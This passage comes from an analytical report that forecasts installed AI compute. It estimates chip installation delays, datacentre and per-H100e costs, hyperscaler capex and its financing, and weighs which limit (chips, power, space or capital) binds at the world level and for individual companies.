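The next table uses growth of 2.5 times a year, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and the 45–53 million that could be sold by the end of 2026. It leaves out chip retirement and assumes datacentres have space for every chip.

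| Delay after sale | Running share | Running at end of 2025 | Running at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 million | 45–53 million |
| One quarter | 80% | 16 million | 36–42 million |
| Two quarters | 63% | 13 million | 28–34 million |
| Three quarters | 50% | 10 million | 23–27 million |

Epoch AI's figure for a two-quarter delay is slightly lower, at 12 million, because it uses actual quarterly sales. Lengthening the delay from one quarter to two would remove about 8 million H100e from the running total at the end of 2026, several times the annual loss from any plausible rate of chip failure. The delay matters less when sales slow. If the total grew by only 20% a year, a two-quarter delay would leave 9% of chips waiting.

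Epoch AI's datacentre records cannot yet show how long the delay is, because they partly rely on an assumption about it. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner bought a quarter earlier. The delay also affects its coverage estimate, which depends on how many chips are running worldwide. If the delay were two quarters, the world total would be smaller, and the sites Epoch AI tracks would hold about 58% of it instead of 46%.

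A forecaster also has to keep the installation delay separate from the datacentre limit. Suppose chips normally take one quarter to install, but a shortage of datacentre space stretches the observed delay to two. Subtracting two quarters of sales from the chip-limited stock could make chips look like the binding constraint when the constraint is space. It is safer to subtract only the normal one quarter of sales and let the datacentre limit account for the rest.

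## How much capital spending allows

The last of the four limits is the number of chips that companies can pay for. Estimating it requires the all-in cost of one H100e and the amount that companies can spend on AI in a year. Prices rose sharply in 2026, and companies increasingly fund their spending with money from lenders and shareholders as well as their own income.

### What a gigawatt and an H100e cost

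Epoch AI's cost model bases the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power on a typical American datacentre that a hyperscaler owns and fills with GB200 racks. It uses server and network costs from SemiAnalysis and construction costs from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend.

The model splits the site's cost into $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for everything else, and chip and rack prices allow a finer split. At 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, the site holds about 478,000 GPUs in 6,600 racks, or 1.2 million H100e. The table assumes $37,000 per GPU and $3.35 million per rack, near the middle of the ranges given earlier.

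| Part | Per gigawatt of IT power | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $17.7 billion | $14,600 |
| Rest of the rack (CPUs, memory, cabling, assembly) | $4.5 billion | $3,800 |
| Network between racks | $3.8 billion | $3,100 |
| Land, building, cooling and power equipment | $12.0 billion | $9,900 |
| Total | $38.0 billion | $31,400 |

The network figure is the $26 billion minus the cost of the racks, so it is the least certain. The earlier examples use $35,000 per H100e, slightly more than this total, which leaves some room for the price rises of 2026.

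Two other sources support the building figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts American construction at about $4 billion for 400 megawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Developers of five sites for Anthropic have raised $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, and may have added money of their own.

Most of the building cost is equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by Bernstein in which mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of a datacentre's total cost. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. Epoch AI's model assumes all the power comes from the grid, so a site with its own gas turbines would cost more.

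In 2025, Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of "server power". If server power excludes the 14% for other computing equipment, this equals $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost the same as the newer model's figure.

Newer chips cost more per gigawatt but less per H100e. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a 1-gigawatt datacentre with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The datacentre would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. At 8.84 H100e per GPU, the racks would provide 2.26 million H100e, so the whole datacentre would cost up to $20,800 per H100e.

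An H100 bought in 2025 was much more expensive for the same computing power. The GPU cost $26,000, the rest of the server added 38% to that, and the GPU's share of the building cost $17,400. The total was over $53,000, excluding any network between servers. Applying the cost of H100 servers to 2027 spending could therefore underestimate the number of H100e by more than half.

### From a year's capex to chips

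The conversion is

H100e bought in a year = capex × share spent on AI ÷ all-in cost per H100e

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Their spending for the year to date passed $515 billion.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
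| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

To meet that guidance, the four would have to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter.

TrendForce covers nine companies: these four, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that their capital spending would rise 106% to more than $957 billion in 2026, then another 60% to over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (金融界, *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%*, 2026). Forecasts for 2026 have been too low all year. In May, TrendForce had just raised its own to $830 billion (*North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, 2026).

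Some of this money is not spent on AI. Amazon builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only 65% ($51.1 billion) of its third-quarter capex. Cloud companies also buy ordinary servers. About 75% of the five largest hyperscalers' capex goes to AI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025). The share has probably risen since that estimate was published in December 2025.

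If AI takes 75% of capital spending by TrendForce's nine companies, they will spend $718 billion on it in 2026, enough for 20.5 million H100e at $35,000 each. That is fewer than the 25–33 million H100e that will be sold this year if sales grow 2.5-fold, as assumed earlier. One reason for the gap is that buyers outside the nine, such as CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and governments, also buy chips. Another is that Google's own chips are much cheaper, at about $5,200 per H100e for a TPUv7 compared with $14,600 for a GB200's GPUs.

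As a check that covers all buyers, TrendForce expects worldwide AI server sales of about $479 billion in 2026. At the price of a complete GB200 rack, $18,400 per H100e, that would buy 26 million H100e, which is within the range estimated from chip sales. Cheaper TPUs would raise that number, and the higher memory prices of 2026 would lower it.

A company can pay for a building long before its chips arrive, so the split of spending between servers and buildings also matters. Google said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking and 35% to datacentres. Servers and networks make up 68% of the total in Epoch AI's cost model, and racks alone make up 69% in Foxconn's figures. Google's split is therefore close to what a company would have if it bought buildings and chips at about the same rate.

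If a company paid for all its buildings a year ahead and its purchases grew by 60% a year, buildings would take 42% of its capex, and the year's spending would buy 16% fewer chips than the formula gives.

Microsoft, by contrast, has shifted its spending toward short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. 张 reports that these made up about 75% of its capex last quarter, compared with 50% a year earlier. Spending on them nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Total capex rose by only 30%, so its growth understates the growth in equipment spending, part of which came from higher memory prices.

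### Why more dollars may not buy more chips

In October TrendForce raised its forecast of capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. It attributed the increase to higher prices for complete servers, component shortages that raise quotes, and suppliers who demand payment in advance. The change adds about $96 billion to the forecast, but this may not buy any more chips in 2027, because the first two factors raise prices and the third moves payments earlier.

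Memory is the main cause of the price rises. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expects a further rise of about 270% in 2026, according to *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). Together, the two rises would multiply prices about sixfold. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion spending plan to more expensive components.

TrendForce also estimates that memory will take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. If Google kept spending 35% of its capex on datacentres, spending 68% on memory would bring the total to 103%, not counting processors. Other companies lease more of their buildings, so they could spend a larger share on memory than Google, but 68% still looks too high as an average. The evidence for the price rises is much stronger.

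The effect of higher memory prices on the cost of an H100e depends on how much the chip designer raises its own prices in response. The HBM for one B300 cost about $4,550 at the price assumed earlier. TrendForce says HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, this would add $1,300–2,500 per H100e, or 4–8% of the all-in cost. If Nvidia raised its prices enough to keep a 75% gross margin, the increase would be four times as large, or 16–32% of the all-in cost.

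Suppose AI capex rises by 60% in 2027, from $718 billion to $1,148 billion. The number of chips bought depends on the price:

| Change in all-in cost per H100e | Cost per H100e | H100e bought in 2027 | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 60% | $56,000 | 20.5 million | None |
| Up 41% | $49,400 | 23.3 million | Up 13% |
| None | $35,000 | 32.8 million | Up 60% |
| Down 25% | $26,250 | 43.7 million | Up 113% |

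The 41% case is based on TrendForce's forecast that AI server sales will rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion while shipments grow by almost 36%. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more.

A Vera Rubin rack at $9.1 million costs 2.7 times as much as a GB200 rack but provides 3.5 times as many H100e, so the price per H100e is 22% lower. The average all-in cost is therefore more likely to fall in 2027 than to rise by 41%, provided Rubin racks make up a large part of the year's purchases and their price does not jump again.

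Revenue growth at some sellers still seems to come more from volume than from higher prices. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the quarter to July, mainly because it sold more of them, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). An analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro suggested in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) that some buyers may have ordered early to avoid price rises. That would shift some spending from later years into 2026.

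### Where the money comes from

Most hyperscalers paid for the first years of the AI boom out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. What remains after capex is free cash flow. The ceiling on spending is therefore

possible capex = operating cash flow + cash reserves + new debt + new shares

Leases can raise the ceiling further, because somebody else then pays for the building or the chips at the start.

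In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle. It fitted exponential trends to the companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, so spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. That date could move by about a quarter depending on where the fit starts and whether it adjusts for seasonal patterns, such as Amazon collecting much of its cash at the end of the year.

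The later accounts show that two companies reached this point well before their own trends implied.

| Company | When the trend reached zero free cash flow | What happened by the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About the second quarter of 2026 | Negative in the third quarter |
| Alphabet | About the first quarter of 2027 | Negative in the second and third quarters |
| Meta | About the third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter |
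| Microsoft | About the third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

These four companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the 12 months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, Oracle's capital spending overtook its operating cash flow before June.

A company whose capex exceeds its operating cash flow can keep spending by selling bonds and shares, as Alphabet has done. Its capex in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, which left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, and bought back no shares. In June it had announced $84.8 billion in share sales, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

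Part of that quarter's deficit was temporary, because Alphabet paid a European fine and built up an inventory of TPU systems to sell. Over nine months, its operating cash flow still grew by 13%. A TPU that Google builds to sell is inventory in Google's accounts and becomes capex only when the buyer records it, so a forecaster who counts chips from the hyperscalers' capex alone would miss it.

Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% the day after it reported its results, erasing more than $500 billion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Advertising revenue had also disappointed, so investors were not reacting to capital spending alone. The lower share price means that Alphabet has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount by selling new shares.

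Alphabet would also find it hard to cut spending quickly, even if its investors preferred that. At the end of September it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations.

Some spending does not appear in a hyperscaler's capex, at least at first. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the $41 billion expected cost of datacentre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors have to provide the remaining $33 billion. A forecaster can also count the same chips twice when one company leases them from another and treats the lease as capex, because the owner's capex already includes them.

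Outside money has to fill a gap that is large but not out of proportion to these companies' size. Reuters figures quoted by The Next Web (2026) show the five hyperscalers' yearly capex rising by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by roughly $340 billion. The remaining $194 billion a year has to come from debt, share sales and lower free cash flow.

### The test case of Anthropic

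AI developers have less cash and shorter track records than hyperscalers, so their borrowing is a harder test of lenders' willingness to fund computing. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the plan.

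The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 gigawatt of Google TPU systems. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo fund a company created to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they always have equipment to seize.

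The largest portion of the debt covered by this guarantee, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. A further $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last, pays 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points compensates lenders for both disadvantages. On the full $38 billion cost of a gigawatt, it would add about $1 billion a year in interest at first, compared with an annual cost of $8.5 billion in Epoch AI's model. Riskier loans would make computing more expensive but would not by themselves stop construction.

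The other $15.2 billion pays for the five datacentre sites. Anthropic rents their capacity through Fluidstack, a cloud company, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' computing capacity. The evidence supports this for 2026 and 2027, especially now that Anthropic's annualised revenue has passed $47 billion, as it did in May. The evidence is weaker for later years, because 87% of the TPU debt depends on Broadcom. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion of debt. Broadcom's share of the risk could reach $580 billion, compared with AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in the quarter to July. Lenders would probably have to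 accept much more of the AI developers' own risk, which they have so far accepted on only $4.5 billion of debt.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that customers will ever pay enough to justify the spending. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* puts direct AI revenue at about 15% of capital spending on AI. It cites David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who calculated that the industry needs $600 billion in yearly revenue to justify its infrastructure, compared with actual revenue of roughly $50–100 billion.

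The 15% figure exaggerates the shortfall because chips and buildings earn money for years. A gigawatt of capacity that costs $38 billion to build needs about $8.5 billion a year, or 22% of that, to cover its capital and running costs. But revenue has to cover these costs for all the capacity in use, not just one year's purchases. If one year's capex is about half of everything spent so far, revenue equal to 15% of that year's capex is only 7–8% of the total investment. That is about a third of what the owners need, although some of the new capacity has not yet had time to earn anything.

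Revenue has grown quickly since those estimates. By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was close to the bottom of the $50–100 billion range. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027", and its prices for older Nvidia chips rose by 30–50% in a quarter, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026). Oracle renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. These results are strong evidence of present demand but weaker evidence that it will last, because many of the largest customers are AI developers that themselves depend on investors.

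Smaller companies may hit a financial limit first. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck in an article introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies have to raise money without a large advertising or software business to support them, so their position is weak evidence about Microsoft's.

The disagreement matters most for forecasts beyond 2027. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that spending will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending instead kept growing 70% a year, it would reach $3.8 trillion in 2029, more than three times the consensus for that year. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure had reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026,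 double its earlier share. Growth of 70% a year would soon require money from far beyond the technology industry.

### Adding up old spending

*Supply Capacity Model* adds up all past capex, so its total includes chips that have been retired. In Vanguard's series, hyperscalers spend $6.6 trillion from 2020 to 2030. If 65% of that goes to servers and networks that last five years, and the buildings all remain in use, about $780 billion of equipment will have been retired by the end of 2030. The $6.6 trillion total would then overstate the surviving investment by 13%.

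Dividing that total by today's cost per H100e also treats old dollars as if they had bought new chips. In 2022 an A100 cost about $12,500 and provided 0.32 H100e, or $39,000 per H100e for the chip alone. The GPUs in a GB200 rack cost $14,600 per H100e, so a dollar spent on GPUs in 2022 bought less than 40% as much computing power. To avoid both errors, a forecaster should convert each year's spending at that year's cost and then apply the survival curve:

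capex limit in year t = Σ (AI capex in year s ÷ all-in cost per H100e in year s) × S(t − s)

Where owners put new racks in old halls, this formula understates the limit, because it charges for a new building each time.

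## Which limit binds, and how that changes

Comparing the four limits in their shared unit may not show which one binds, because the uncertainties are often larger than the gaps between them. Chip sales up to the end of 2026 should total 45–53 million H100e, while AI datacentres could have 26–68 gigawatts of facility power, enough for 22–57 million H100e at 1.2 kilowatts each. Forecasters therefore also need direct evidence of what buyers are short of.

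### Signs of a binding limit

A binding limit leaves other inputs idle, so the simplest sign is whatever is piling up.

| What is idle | Likely limit | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips in warehouses | Electricity or datacentre space | Normal installation time |
| Powered, cooled halls without servers | Chips | A delivery due within weeks |
| Unsold chips at the manufacturers | Money or demand | A change of chip generation, or late datacentres |
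| Running chips without users | Demand | Maintenance |

The rental price of computing helps to distinguish a shortage of financing from a shortage of demand. If users want more computing but chip buyers cannot finance it, rents stay high while manufacturers have unsold chips, whereas rents fall if users lose interest.

A shortage of datacentre space may not fill warehouses with uninstalled chips, because buyers plan ahead. Amazon usually buys servers "a few months" before a datacentre opens, according to *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). If a site is running late, a company like this can order its chips later, and the shortage then shows up as slower chip orders.

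### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a limit is the value of one more unit of it:

shadow price = rise in the installed stock ÷ increase in that limit alone

When electricity is the binding limit, one more gigawatt allows about 1 million H100e of new chips to be installed, which is the gigawatt's shadow price. At an October 2026 rent of $2.74 per H100e an hour, those chips would bring in $24 billion a year if fully rented. Generating equipment for a gigawatt costs about $2 billion. When chips are the binding limit, the shadow price is zero because an extra gigawatt adds no compute.

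The shadow price of a wafer works the same way. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that phones would use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of them to AI would allow about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs, or 6.2 million H100e. Each wafer moved would add 57 H100e, but only if there is enough memory and packaging to finish the chips.

A shadow price applies only until another limit binds. In the earlier invented example, electricity became the binding limit after 4 gigawatts of space were added. If two limits bind at the same level, raising only one adds nothing, but cutting either one reduces the total.

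Market prices give a rough idea of shadow prices, since the owner of the scarcest input can charge far more than it costs to produce. But market prices can understate shadow prices. TSMC, for example, avoids large price rises, so part of its wafer shortage appears as unfilled orders rather than higher prices.

### 2023: chips

There is strong evidence that chips were the limit in 2023. Demand for H100s surged after ChatGPT's release, and packaging lines could not keep up. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, server makers sharply widened their profit margins during the 2023–2024 shortage. Buyers would have had little reason to pay such high prices if they had nowhere to run the servers.

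Some places were already short of power. Dominion had paused datacentre connections in Virginia in 2022, but AI chip sales were still small enough that companies could build elsewhere.

### 2024 and 2025: power and space, for some

CNAS says power for datacentres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. It cites a CSIS report from March 2025, which assumed that electricity was the tightest limit and was published too early to cover most of 2025. Statements from buyers are better evidence. Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft lacked finished buildings near power, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said in March 2026 that the bottleneck had "been power in the past".

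Factory records are some evidence against a worldwide power limit. The four large chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity around the start of 2025 and nearly all of the world's HBM at the end of that year. If power had held back most buyers, chip orders should have fallen below what the factories could make.

Rental prices do not fit it either. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and cloud companies had been competing to rent out their GPUs. The arrival of Blackwell could explain part of this fall. Rental prices are also weak evidence about the hyperscalers, which mostly build for themselves.

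The most likely explanation is that manufacturers sold nearly all the chips they could make, while some of the largest buyers struggled to find places to run them. In that case, power and space limited companies such as Microsoft but probably not the world as a whole. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million were not yet running. If chips take a quarter to install, that would explain 4 million of these, but we cannot tell from the records how many of the rest were waiting for power.

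### 2026: chips again

In early 2026, chip sellers and buyers agreed that chips were the limit. In remarks quoted by Stratechery, TSMC's Wei said he had asked his customers' customers about electricity. He said they had begun work on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that their bottleneck was silicon. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the bottleneck, "Right now, again, it's chips." According to CNAS, Google reportedly could not raise TPU production to its 2026 target because it had not reserved enough manufacturing capacity.

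*AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of disclosures by 42 companies, found in August that all six memory and storage makers in the review had sold out. Its view that memory was the tightest input is supported by a shift in the profit from scarcity from Nvidia to its suppliers. Micron's gross margin reached 85%, while Nvidia expected its own to fall to 71–72% because of memory costs.

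Some companies still named power as a limit. TeraWulf, which rents out powered sites, called it the defining constraint, but TeraWulf benefits if customers believe that. Stronger evidence comes from the server maker Supermicro, which had no such interest and blamed disappointing revenue on customers' delays with power, cooling and networking.

### Late 2026: conflicting evidence

By autumn, more people in the industry were naming power and space as the limits. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that the company could ship "significantly more" chips but doubted whether customers would deploy them on time, CRN reported. This is stronger evidence than a complaint from a power company, because a chip seller would normally prefer to say that its customers can use everything it makes.

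In October, analysts at Morgan Stanley wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". They expect American datacentre developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run the chips sold in that period. Bryant also cites the research firm Currence, which found that half of the large datacentre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground.

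Skilled labour is also a constraint. *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour* (Stan, 2026) reports that executives from NTT Data, Brookfield and Infosys named electricity and skilled workers, not chips, as the limits. NTT Data's chief executive, Abhijit Dubey, said an American electrician now earns about $200,000 and that equipment can take 42 weeks to arrive. In the stock-and-flow model, a shortage of electricians lowers the datacentre limit.

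On 12 October, Tan instead called capital the biggest constraint, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. Dubey said the next day that capital was not an issue. Tan seems to have been thinking partly of later years. 李's *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒* reports that Tan expects the wafer shortage to ease in 2028 or 2029 and demand for computing to exceed supply until 2029 or 2030. If both happen, a lack of capital could be the reason supply remains below demand at the end of the decade.

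Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, takes the most extreme view, that most GPUs are uninstalled. He argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases of chips that take years to install. He obtained data showing that Microsoft had about 2.2 million GPUs and 2 gigawatts of capacity for them, although he could not confirm whether OpenAI's share was included.

With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, a nine-month delay between sale and operation would mean that half of all chips sold were not yet installed. Such a delay is longer than the evidence suggests, but possible. A two-year delay would leave only about 8 million H100e running at the end of 2026. The sites that Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, enough for about 14 million H100e even at 1.5 kilowatts each. Even if every other AI datacentre in the world were empty, nearly half of the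 capacity at these sites would have to be unused while cloud companies were telling customers that they had sold out.

Chip supply probably still limits the world total of installed compute in late 2026, but other limits are nearly as tight. TSMC said in October that customers kept raising their requests, and in December it was still short of wafers. Those requests are partly for chips that will arrive in 2027 or later, so they are weaker evidence about how much datacentre space is available today. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* forecasts that electricity will become the limit from 2027. Power or space already limits a growing number of American buyers.

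### H100 rents as a test

Before late 2025, most people in the market expected H100 rents to drop as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Instead they rose.

| Date | Chip and type of price | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | 2.35 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, completed rentals | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, advertised | 3.53 |
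| Late November 2026 | B200, implied rent | 9.52 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, and they show a rise of 38%. Both come from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. The October prices are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the B200 price is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so its rent was roughly $3.80 per H100e.

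A rise in an old chip's rental price after a better chip arrives is strong evidence that computing capacity in operation is scarce, and it counts against weak demand being the limit in 2026. Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business says it has sold out into 2028, which also counts against weak demand.

It is hard to tell a chip shortage from a power shortage by looking at chip rental prices, because either one keeps the number of running chips below what users want. The prices of the separate inputs are more useful. If power were the only limit, a running H100 would rent for a high price, but a new server without a power connection would be hard to sell.

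In early 2026, server makers raised prices by more than their component costs had risen, which suggests that the servers themselves were scarce. Some cloud companies delayed or dropped projects as a result, which pushed rents up further. Datacentre space was scarce too. Digital Realty, a large datacentre landlord, raised rents on renewed leases by 25.4% in the second quarter, up from 5.0% the quarter before. Only about 1% of North American space was vacant.

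### Why companies disagree at the same moment

Servers and space can both be scarce because different companies are short of different things. In late 2025 Microsoft's main concern was energy, while in early 2026 OpenAI's was chips. CNAS attributes such differences to each company's existing contracts, supply agreements and spending plans. The two companies' statements were also about three months apart, so a change in the market could explain part of the difference. But shortages also differed within a shorter period, July and August 2026, when Elon Musk said Tesla would not have enough AI chips and Supermicro's customers were waiting for power.

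Suppose there are only two companies, with these invented numbers:

| Million H100e | Company A | Company B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Powered space | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Running | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Chips waiting | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Empty space | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only 13 million H100e are running, because Company A is short of space and Company B is short of chips. A forecaster who used only the totals, 17 million H100e of chips and space for 16 million, would expect 16 million to be running and would identify space as the only limit.

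The minimum of the world totals is only an upper bound on what can be installed, as with the two regions in the earlier example. It equals the sum of the companies' own minimums only when the same limit is tightest for every company.

Shadow prices also differ. Another million chips would increase the number running by a million if they went to Company B, but would add nothing if they went to Company A. In the world totals, however, extra chips appear useless everywhere.

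Companies can close the gap by renting datacentre space or computing capacity from each other. If Company A rented Company B's empty halls, 16 million H100e would run. Google already rents outside capacity as a stopgap, and SpaceX rents out its own. But an empty hall may have the wrong cooling for the waiting racks, or its owner may be keeping it for chips due next month.

Trade between regions is harder. Spare power in Texas does not help a company that needs its servers in Denmark, where the grid operator paused new connections in March with about 60 gigawatts of projects in the queue. Denmark's peak demand is about 7 gigawatts. CNAS warns that if the United States restricted chip exports to allies, powered datacentres could again become the limit for American companies, because many of them build abroad.

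### Three objections to the minimum rule

AI companies can raise the chip limit by outbidding phone makers for wafers and memory, so a forecast that holds the limit fixed will be too low. But the effect within a year is modest. Even moving a quarter of phone wafers to AI chips would add only 6.2 million H100e, compared with expected sales of 25–33 million in 2026.

Memory supply responds slowly too. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so converting all the freed capacity would increase HBM output by only 20–27%. Memory makers also had less reason to convert in 2026, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM.

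DRAM contract prices roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, yet Micron's volume grew by only a few percent. A fixed supply limit is therefore a good approximation over a few quarters, but it becomes a poor one over several years as new factories open.

**Buyers who expect a power shortage order fewer chips.** CNAS points out that smaller orders also give chip makers less reason to expand. The limits are therefore not independent. Suppose there is power for 40 million H100e and factories could supply chips for 50 million, but buyers order only enough for 42 million. The lower of the power and chip supply limits still gives the right total, 40 million. But if power for another 10 million unexpectedly becomes available, the total rises only to the 42 million ordered, not to 50 million.

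Manufacturers behave similarly. TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its supply of 3-nanometre wafers, since extra packaging lines would sit idle without more wafers. Limits that start far apart therefore tend to converge, and a small change can then switch which one binds.

**Companies use scarce inputs more efficiently.** When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to Rubin, which provides far more computing power per chip. Datacentre owners who are short of power can replace old chips with efficient ones, as BloombergNEF suggests. A forecaster can account for this by assuming that each H100e needs fewer wafers or kilowatts every year. The minimum rule is wrong only if the forecaster keeps those requirements fixed while companies adapt.

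### When a softer rule fits better

Economists often replace the minimum with a constant-elasticity function, which lets a plentiful input partly make up for a scarce one. For a chip limit C and an electricity limit E, both in H100e, one version is

installed stock = [w × (C^ρ + E^ρ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the minimum. The weight w determines whether the result is above or below the minimum. The table uses an invented value, σ = 0.2. It assumes enough chips for 50 million H100e and enough electricity for 40 million.

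| Rule | Installed stock (millions) | Gain from 1 million more of electricity limit | Gain from 1 million more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 40.0 | 1.00 million | 0 |
| Companies can adapt (w = ½) | 43.7 | 0.77 million | 0.25 million |
| Companies are mismatched (w = 1) | 36.7 | 0.65 million | 0.21 million |

With w = ½, the total exceeds 40 million because owners use the extra chips to replace inefficient ones. This suits forecasts several years ahead, when companies have had time to adapt. With w = 1, the total is below 40 million because some companies have more chips than they can power while others have spare power, as in the two-company example. For that example, the formula gives 13.8 million, which is much closer to the true 13 million than the minimum, 16 million. Setting w = 1 suits a world total for the next year or two when the limits are close together.

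The softer rule is harder to use because it requires values for σ and w. AI chip sales have been large for only about four years, which is too short a record to estimate either with much confidence. The minimum is also more accurate for a single datacentre, where a chip without power does no computing.

The minimum also works well for the world when one limit is far below the others. If chips allowed 100 million H100e and electricity 40 million, the mismatched version would give 39.7 million, almost the same as the minimum. Under either rule, another million chips would add almost nothing.

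## From installed chips to usable compute

A stock measured in H100e gives the operations that chips could perform in a second at full speed. To estimate the useful work they do in a year, a forecaster multiplies by three more terms:

useful operations a year = installed stock × peak operations per second × seconds in a year × share of time available × utilisation

Availability is the share of hours in which a chip is working and has a job. Utilisation is the share of its peak performance that it reaches during those hours. Some published utilisation rates already average in the idle hours, so a forecaster who uses one should leave out the availability term.

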